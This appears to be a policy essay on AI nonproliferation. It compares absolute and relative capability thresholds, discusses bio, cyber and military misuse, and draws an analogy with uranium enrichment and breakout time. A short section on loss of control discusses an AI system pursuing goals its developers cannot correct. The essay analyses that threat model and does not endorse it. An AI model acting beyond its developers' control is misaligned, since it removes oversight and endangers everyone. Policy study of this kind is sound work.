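A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of models, which postpones the date when a capability becomes widely available. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting preparation start sooner. When she wrote, Toner believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Her argument implies that the lag protects people from a harm if it is longer than the time defenders need to prepare for that harm. With a lag of seven months, a defence that takes three months would be ready in time, but one that takes two years would come 17 months too late.

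### Harms that a lead may not prevent

Scher and colleagues support building defences but don't expect them to be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker because attacks are cheap and defence is infeasible. Others may eventually favour the defender, but only after a period in which AI can attack infrastructure that nobody has yet hardened. Superintelligence could also lead to new kinds of weapon, such as advanced nanotechnology. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one dangerous technology will be too difficult to defend against.

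They don't demonstrate this, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since many of the technologies do not exist. But one such technology would be enough to matter. If defenders can never prepare adequately for a capability, no lag is long enough, and the threshold for that capability becomes absolute rather than relative.

A stronger model does not guarantee a defence either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor.

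Toner accepts some of these limits. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't like humanity's chances. Someone might also discover a technique that makes widely available models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. She doesn't promise that adaptation will work, but she prefers it because she expects indefinite restrictions on access to be ineffective and invasive.

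### Biological misuse

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

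Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference could be due to chance. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further through the procedures, even when its members did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

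The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

The models in the trial now help us judge what outsiders already have. Participants gained access to GPT-5 in August 2025, and CAISI found the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable in April 2026, although it did not compare them on biology. If the two are also similar in that field, anyone with enough chips can run a model comparable to one that gave novices modest help at most. An absolute threshold set at the level of the best models of mid-2025 would therefore have been too low for this harm.

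Newer models may be more useful. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry report, according to which several leading laboratories restricted their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. A trial with undergraduates is also weak evidence of what a state could do, because a state has trained biologists.

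Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling what an attacker needs besides information, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA. Such controls would probably hold back individuals more than states, some of which could make these things themselves. Once an engineered pathogen is spreading, a better AI model might design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. An absolute threshold is therefore easier to justify for engineered pathogens than for other kinds of deliberate misuse.

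### Cyberattack

The relative view is more plausible for hacking, because a defender who finds a software flaw first can remove it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how the relative ease of attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their model of hacking, a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender independently finds *D*. The attacker can use only those the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

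*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws. In the last column, the defender finds three times as many flaws as the attacker until it has found all 100.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if the defender finds equally many | Usable if the defender finds three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 19 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

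At first, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Beyond a certain point it helps the defender, who eventually finds them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. A threefold lead for the defender cuts the attacker's best result from 25 usable flaws to about eight, but makes little difference while both sides are finding few flaws.

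The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which favours the defender because real software changes constantly. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If AI tools led both sides to the same flaws, the defender would do better than the table suggests.

A flaw remains dangerous after the defender finds it, until someone writes a fix and installs it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave selected organisations early use of its model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. The project served as an adaptation buffer, since Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long. Within about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Progress was then limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

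In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) observed that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its claims, and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

Patching was slow even before this. According to SecurityWeek, the telecommunications company Verizon found that the median time for full patching rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38%. The median organisation also had about 50% more of these flaws to fix.

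Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into an organisation's systems. Flaws accounted for 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed, and stolen passwords for 13%. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to AI, but expect new AI models to make it worse. Reports of new flaws are also overwhelming the people who handle them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says backlogs have caused some programmes that collect such reports to close, including one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

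The median time to fix a flaw, 43 days, is much shorter than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. But organisations fully patched only 26% of the listed flaws, and the median presumably covers only those. A longer lag would not help with the rest unless organisations also changed how they work. If the defender in the model above finds all 100 flaws but fixes only 26, an attacker who finds 50 can use 37 of them on average, instead of none.

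The relative view can still hold for hacking, because the leaders' models can find flaws before outsiders' models do, and organisations that install fixes promptly benefit. But most of the work of turning that lead into protection falls to organisations that have no lead of their own, such as hospitals and water companies.

### Military advantage

An army's strength matters mainly in comparison with its opponent's, so a relative threshold suits military uses of AI well. Pilz and colleagues note that where one side can gain only by outperforming the other, even a small advantage can bring large benefits, as a slight speed advantage does in automated share trading. An outsider whose military AI is two years behind the leaders' might pose little threat to them but could still overwhelm a neighbour that has none, so the coalition would have to decide whether to protect non-members.

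A constant lead also does not guarantee constant safety. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine missile attacks on a ship, in which the expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, and every surviving missile hits. Then 4% of the missiles get through, which is four hits from 100 missiles and 40 hits from 1,000. If AI made weapons cheaper for both sides, a defender could keep its two-to-one advantage and suffer ten times the damage.

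Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fire enough interceptors to block every path to a ship, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defence against drone swarms might improve at large scale, since drones can coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they are not confident. A coalition that relies on its lead would therefore need to know how the damage from each weapon changes with scale.

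### Loss of control

A sufficiently capable AI system might pursue goals that its developers did not intend and could not correct. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who built a superintelligence would threaten everyone. On that view, the threat would be the same whether the builder was first or two years behind.

The leaders could use a better system to defend against an uncontrolled one only if they could control the better system, and Pilz and colleagues accept that this may not be possible. They add that careful leaders could lose their lead by spending time on safety instead of capability. Even if the leaders recognised that a model was uncontrollable and refused to deploy it, falling costs would let others build one later. Toner explicitly leaves the risk of uncontrollable systems out of her argument, because people have long experience of powerful tools in the wrong hands but none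 of machines more capable than themselves.

If the leaders solved the control problem first, they could perhaps protect everyone else, but Scher and colleagues do not think AI developers are on course to solve it in time. An absolute threshold therefore fits this risk best, though it is hard to set because nobody knows how much training would produce a system that its developers cannot control. Scher and colleagues propose a cautious limit for that reason.

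### The thresholds that AI companies set

Leading AI companies have faced a similar choice in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose policies address AI that can improve AI. Google DeepMind is partly concerned about outsiders, because misuse of a model that speeds up AI research could help others obtain powerful models unsafely.

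These frameworks mostly define danger in absolute terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for instance, rates a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create known threats. The rating doesn't depend on what competitors have built.

However, the same framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's policy from the same period contained a similar provision. The reasoning is that one company's restraint prevents little harm if the capability is already available elsewhere.

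The drawback is that the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others. An agreement between states would have the same problem if it let members exceed its limits whenever an outsider did. Without that exception, though, states might refuse to join for fear of falling behind.

### Performance ceilings and "meek" models

The relative view also assumes that a lead in compute keeps producing better models. Pilz and colleagues describe *performance ceilings*, levels beyond which extra compute adds little or no practical value. For example, computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate digit reader would be of little use. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect weakens but the access effect continues, and outsiders gradually catch up.

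Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in a working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that the same could happen to language models (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI*, 2026). They compare a leading model whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" model whose budget stays at $1,000. The leader's advantage in prediction error grows at first, then shrinks even though the difference in spending keeps increasing.

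Under scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar proportion of the remaining avoidable error, so the gap in error between leader and follower can shrink even if the ratio of their compute stays the same. Suppose that proportion is 30% and the leader always has 100 times the follower's effective compute. If the follower's avoidable error is 1.00, the leader's is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, a gap of 0.51. After better chips and algorithms have raised both sides' effective compute 1,000-fold, the follower's error is 0.34 and the leader's is 0.17, so the gap has fallen by two-thirds.

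A smaller gap in prediction error doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability, since skills such as adding three-digit numbers can appear suddenly after a small increase in compute. The MIT team acknowledges that small differences can matter greatly in competitive settings, and that its model may not hold for AI trained on synthetic data, because such AI could learn skills that humans lack. The team also found that scores converge on MMLU, but scores on any test like this must converge eventually because no AI can score above 100%.

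The widening gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best American models does not suggest that convergence is near.

If models do converge, the relative view would be considerably weaker. The leaders would still have more chips for running models, but their models would no longer be much better than an outsider's. Convergence would matter less for an absolute threshold, because outsiders could reach a dangerous level below the ceiling anyway. The MIT team suggests that governments regulate large companies while the gap is still wide, so that those companies can design safety procedures before similar models are widespread.

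### When the coalition halts

The relative view depends on a growing lead, which a coalition gives up when it halts development. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the US technological lead among the costs of their draft treaty. Once an outsider has caught up, the members' remaining advantages are their larger stock of chips and any defences they have built.

The halt also removes the early warning that Toner's adaptation buffer relies on, so the members have to prepare for a capability that nobody has been able to test, though they may have more time to do it. Open-weight models now trail the leaders by four to eight months, whereas the isolated outsider in the earlier example, with no model to copy, needed four to 17 years. Governments could use those years to build defences that don't require knowing exactly what the capability will be, such as faster patching, disease monitoring and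 stockpiles of protective equipment. The draft treaty would also let members keep using existing AI models, which could help.

A halted coalition therefore has to plan around how long an outsider would take to reach Capability X, rather than how far the outsider lags behind the leaders. If defences against Capability X are not ready when an outsider approaches it, the members could try to stop the outsider or resume development to get there first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

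## What does the spread of uranium enrichment show?

Governments have tried before to contain a dangerous technology while it was becoming cheaper. In 1945, enriching uranium for a bomb took one of the largest factories in the world. By the 1960s, a few dozen people could do it in a building the size of a school canteen. After that, many more states could have built nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

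### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, whose atoms are about 1% heavier. Enrichment removes uranium-238 to raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The number depends on how much uranium goes in as feed (*F*) and comes out as product (*P*) and waste (*W*), and on the share of uranium-235, *x*, in each:

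SWU = *P* × *V*(*x*ₚ) + *W* × *V*(*x*_w) − *F* × *V*(*x*_f), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its benchmark for one bomb. The table shows the formula's results for that amount, assuming that enrichment starts with natural uranium and leaves waste that is 0.3% uranium-235.

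| Enrichment level | SWU to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at that level | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 3,200 | 59% |
| 5% | 3,600 | 67% |
| 20% | 4,800 | 89% |
| 60% | 5,200 | 97% |
| 90% | 5,400 | 100% |

Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 3.67% has only 26. Enrichment removes most of the uranium-238 before the uranium is good reactor fuel, so a stock of low-enriched uranium is much closer to weapons grade than its percentage suggests.

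### From diffusion to centrifuges and lasers

Gaseous diffusion, the first method to work on an industrial scale, pumps a gaseous uranium compound through porous membranes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly faster, so each step raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of only 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 means raising that ratio 1,260-fold, which takes at least ln(1,260)/ln(1.0043), or about 1,660, successive steps.

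The United States built its first diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. The plant covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, according to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

A gas centrifuge spins the same gas at very high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall of the cylinder. Each step raises the ratio by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, so about 40 steps are enough at the upper figure. One machine handles very little gas. The earliest models produced 1 SWU a year or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, so making enough uranium for one bomb a year would have taken more than 5,000 of them. But the machines are small.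 Kemp, quoted by Milan, writes that a centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014, it might have cost as little as $20 million.

By the industry's usual figures, diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU and a modern centrifuge about 50. Producing 5,400 SWU a year would therefore take an average of 1.5 megawatts by diffusion and 31 kilowatts by centrifuge, and the centrifuge figure is roughly what 25 American homes use. Older centrifuges used more electricity than modern ones. The Oak Ridge plant also produced far more than one bomb's worth a year, so its floor area can't fairly be compared with that of Kemp's small plant. But nobody could have shrunk a diffusion plant to fit in a cafeteria, because it would still have needed well over a thousand steps.

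Lasers might reduce the size of a plant further. The Australian company Silex Systems is developing a process in which a laser acts only on molecules that contain uranium-235, which makes them easier to separate from the rest. The process is still experimental, and no reliable public figure exists for its energy use. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA.

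A large diffusion plant is visible from the air and needs its own power supply, while a small centrifuge plant can occupy an ordinary building and draw no more power than the buildings around it. Centrifuges also run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in and releases little uranium for a detector to find. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, inside a building that satellites had photographed many times.

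### How centrifuges spread

American physicists first separated isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses) in a centrifuge in 1934. According to Kemp's *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009), the United States led in centrifuge design until it dropped the immature technology during the wartime bomb project. The Soviet Union continued developing centrifuges with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, returned to the West in 1956 and rebuilt the Soviet design from memory.

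American officials had already started to keep the technology from others. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, record that Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a West German firm in 1954 and that the occupation authorities blocked the sale. In 1960, the United States persuaded its allies to classify their centrifuge research. West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom continued to develop the machines in secret. In 1970, they signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop them jointly, which led to the enrichment company Urenco.

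The secrecy failed at a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco's Dutch partner, where the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked from 1972. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan was enriching uranium by 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004, about 16 years after the network began selling.

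### Can any state build centrifuges?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that Khan's customers did not need him. He thinks nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters can control. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp said his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and drew on conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. The necessary machine tools were state of the art in the 1950s but ordinary by the 1980s. He found that existing controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

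Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports the central result, that 13 of 20 states built enrichment plants without outside help. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he adds that remote detection is unlikely. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 14 countries that obtained centrifuges with few people and little technology. The difference between the two counts does not affect the argument.

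Kemp also relies on studies that the American and British governments kept secret at the time. One of them appears in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. In it, Union Carbide, a contractor to the US nuclear programme, concluded that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant to enrich uranium for a few weapons, and that even a relatively undeveloped country could do it.

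The same study supports the view that controls slow countries down. Union Carbide found that such a country would need help from more experienced ones to finish quickly. Pakistan had that help and was enriching uranium within about three years of Khan's return. Iran bought from the network in 1987 but didn't enrich uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Export controls don't explain all 19 years of that delay, because Iran suspended its work during negotiations with European governments.

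Kemp concedes that some states, including Libya and possibly Iraq, fail because they cannot run a research programme, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. His evidence is strongest for countries with an industrial base. Italy and Sweden, two of his examples of independent development, had strong engineering industries. Their success shows that controls could not have stopped a country like Sweden, but it is weaker evidence of how long a poor state would take.

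The two views are compatible if the question is when a state will succeed. Kemp makes a good case that a determined and competent government will eventually build centrifuges. Controls can still delay it, and a ten-year delay may outlast the government that wanted the bomb. But the delay does little good if nobody uses it to reduce the state's reasons for wanting one.

### How the rules changed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed in 1978 on conditions for selling nuclear equipment.

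The group initially paid little attention to ordinary industrial goods that can also be used in a weapons programme. Iraq bought many of these in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had run a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at a site where the IAEA had been inspecting declared material. The group extended its controls to these "dual-use" goods in 1992.

The IAEA had trouble in Iraq because its inspectors checked mainly what governments declared. In 1997, its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement under which a state gives the agency more information and access to more places, so that inspectors can look for undeclared work as well as check declared stocks. Another rule requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, whereas the older rule let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

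Iran already knew how to enrich uranium when it negotiated its 2015 deal with six world powers. The negotiators planned around *breakout time*, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its commitments. The basic calculation is the separative work still needed divided by the amount the state's centrifuges can do each year.

The deal limited Iran for ten years to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, which do about 0.9 SWU a year each, or about 4,600 SWU together. Enriching a bomb's worth from natural uranium requires 5,400 SWU, or about 14 months of work by these centrifuges. The deal also limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stock to 300 kg of uranium gas, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Producing that stock takes roughly 950 SWU, so starting from it would shorten the time to just under a year, close to the American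 negotiators' target.

A cap on centrifuges alone would have been of little use if Iran could build up a large stock of uranium enriched to 20% or 60%, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade would already be done. Breakout time also covers only known plants, so the deal relied on the Additional Protocol to make secret plants harder to hide.

### Iran since 2015

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it started enriching to 60%. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at that level by 13 June 2025. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution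 reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the stock would be enough for ten weapons, by the IAEA's standard, if enriched further.

Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes so little extra work that the plant allowed under the 2015 deal could produce enough for one bomb from this stock in about five days, not counting the time to rearrange the centrifuges and build the weapon.

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Israel and the United States began attacking again on 28 February 2026.

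The bombing reduced Iran's capacity, but it also ended most outside knowledge of the programme. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). In November 2026, its inspectors could not say where the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was, or the 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency had estimated that more than 200 kg of the 60% material remained at one site.

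Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Few states have faced closer scrutiny than Iran, so this supports Kemp's claim that small plants are hard to find.

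The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. After the board last did so, in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions. The 2015 deal suspended them, and European governments brought them back in 2025, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) describes. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because both can veto it.

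On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief argued that the IAEA cannot demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran also says it built underground sites because it feared such strikes. Threats of force may have slowed the programme, but by this account they also helped make it harder to observe.

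### Why so few states built the bomb

At least twenty countries have built or acquired centrifuge technology, according to Kemp in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Of the nine, only Pakistan made its first weapons with centrifuges. The spread of centrifuges therefore led to far fewer new nuclear powers than a forecast based on technical capability would have predicted.

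Many states that could have built a bomb had no pressing need for one. American security guarantees cover Japan, South Korea and much of Europe, which makes a bomb of their own less useful. Security ties also give Washington a means of pressure, which it used in the 1970s to push South Korea and Taiwan to drop work that could have led to weapons. Kemp argues that most states value strong economic and political relations above an arsenal, and that the NPT has made abstention a norm of responsible conduct. He thinks most capable states are satisfied knowing they could build a bomb if they needed one.

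Cost matters too, since a state must pay for a weapons programme and then for the sanctions that follow. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) notes that several countries now developing nuclear power, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are in unstable regions and may have reasons to want weapons. Even so, governments rarely go from a power programme to a bomb.

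The effects of security guarantees and outside pressure are hard to separate, because the states with the strongest guarantees were also the most exposed to pressure. The exceptions still fit the explanation well, since North Korea has few foreign ties to lose and Pakistan faced a larger neighbour that had already tested a device. Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for assurances, and Kemp warned in 2014 that events such as the conflict there could lead other states to reconsider doing without nuclear weapons.

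A coalition limiting AI could expect similar restraint from states that trust its members and depend on them. But the benefits of abstaining are less clear for AI. A country can run nuclear reactors on uranium enriched to 5%, without enriching any to near 90%. An AI model that can do advanced scientific research may be valuable to an economy for the same reasons that make it dangerous, so a state that gives up the dangerous capability may have to give up its economic value as well.

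### How far the analogy reaches

Physics sets the amount of separative work needed to produce a bomb's worth of enriched uranium, and that amount has hardly changed since 1945. Better machines made each unit of that work cheaper, as better chips do for each FLOP. Enrichment has no close equivalent to algorithmic progress, apart from bomb designs that need less uranium. A limit of 5,060 centrifuges of a given type is about as restrictive after ten years as on the first day, whereas a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits a more capable model each year as algorithms improve.

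Enrichment also improved much more slowly than AI. If the 50-fold fall in electricity per SWU took 30 years, it averaged about 1.14-fold a year. If the compute required for AI falls 10-fold a year, a 50-fold fall takes about 20 months, and at 3-fold a year it takes about three and a half years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took about four years to agree on its first published guidelines after India's test, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Delays of that length were tolerable for centrifuges, but if an AI agreement took six years to change its rules, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall more than 700-fold in that time, even at 3-fold a year.

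The AI coalition has one advantage in physical supply. Kemp's argument depends on the basic centrifuge being simple enough for a competent country to make for itself. Hardly any country can make an advanced AI chip, so export controls should hold longer for new chips than they did for centrifuges.

Uranium is also easier to account for than software. A government that wants ten bombs has to enrich enough uranium for ten, and inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves a plant. They can also find traces long after the work has stopped. Part of Iran's dispute with the IAEA concerns uranium particles found at undeclared sites. A finished training run leaves no such residue. A stolen model is useful much sooner than a stolen centrifuge design. After Khan stole Urenco's designs, Pakistan still had to build and run thousands of centrifuges, but a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough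 chips to run it.

With a published model, as with Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, someone else has already done most of the work. But a later government could surrender Iran's stock, which is held in particular containers, whereas nobody can recall a published model.

Large training runs are still easier to detect than small enrichment plants. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, the 3,250 H100s needed for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days draw about 4 megawatts, more than a hundred times as much as an efficient centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth a year. But if the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, training an equally capable model would draw 40 kilowatts after two years, little more than the centrifuge plant. At 3-fold a year, the same drop would take just over four years. Inspectors who rely on electricity use to find hidden training would then have the problem that the IAEA has with small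 centrifuge plants, which draw too little power to stand out.

The most important difference for planning is that nuclear negotiators have an agreed threshold. Some physicists think 25 kg is too high, because a skilled designer could build a weapon with less, but the fixed figure let Iran and the six powers calculate breakout time and trade limits on centrifuges against limits on stockpiles. The AI equivalent is *C*, the compute that a dangerous capability requires, which nobody knows until a model has that capability.

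A coalition could agree on a figure anyway, as the IAEA did, and accept that it is a convention. It would have to lower the figure as algorithms improve, and each revision would reopen an argument that nuclear negotiators had to settle only once. Secrecy about training methods could slow the fall in *C*, though the Khan case shows how much one employee of a subcontractor can carry away.

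## Can know-how that saves compute be kept from outsiders?

An outsider that can use the leaders' methods might close a hundredfold gap in compute in about two years, whereas one working alone would need more than four. A coalition could gain that extra time by keeping its methods secret. But scientists rely on publication to check and build on each other's work, and most of that work has nothing to do with dangerous AI.

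Governments can leave secrecy to the companies, prosecute theft, require licenses for sharing technical data, classify research or ban it. The stricter measures leave fewer ways for know-how to reach outsiders but do more damage to research that nobody wants to stop.

### Voluntary secrecy

Scientists have sometimes kept results secret without being told to. Around the start of the Second World War, physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold findings that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes what was probably the most important case. Researchers found that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite an excellent material for controlling a chain reaction, and did not publish the measurement. German scientists measured the absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Secrecy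 helped only because the German scientists had made a mistake that publication would have corrected.

AI companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, and they have become more secretive. Much of the industry, including OpenAI, now keeps its training procedures secret, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators, reports that Google said it withheld details of compute and architecture because disclosing them could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models. Meta's score fell by 23 points in a year. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

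Developers of downloadable models also disclose less than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models whose developers had described the training data made up over 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. These shares partly reflect which models users prefer, so conference papers are a better sign of what companies hold back. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences and found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024. The remaining industry papers document their methods better, perhaps because companies now publish mainly what no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

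Companies keep profitable know-how secret, but that is not always the know-how that would help an outsider most. Barnett points out that frontier companies were still publishing research in 2026 on training a model across distant sites. That research would be especially useful to a state with chips scattered over several buildings.

Chinese developers also publish a great deal. DeepSeek's papers on its V3 and R1 models explain the methods in detail, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish technical reports on their models. If American companies alone kept their methods secret, other states could still learn from the Chinese ones. If China joined the coalition and its companies stopped publishing, a small outsider might lose more than it now does from OpenAI's secrecy.

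### How long a secret lasts

The method for training reasoning models, for example, did not stay secret for long. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. It said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but it withheld the details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining its method, and Moonshot AI described a similar model the same week. Mark Chen of OpenAI said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

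The secret therefore lasted about four months after the announcement. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so this is not a clean test of rediscovery. But two companies reached similar results at the same time, which suggests that any strong laboratory could have found the idea. By releasing o1, OpenAI had also shown competitors that the approach worked. A company that sells its models can hardly avoid revealing this, but a coalition that had stopped releasing stronger models could.

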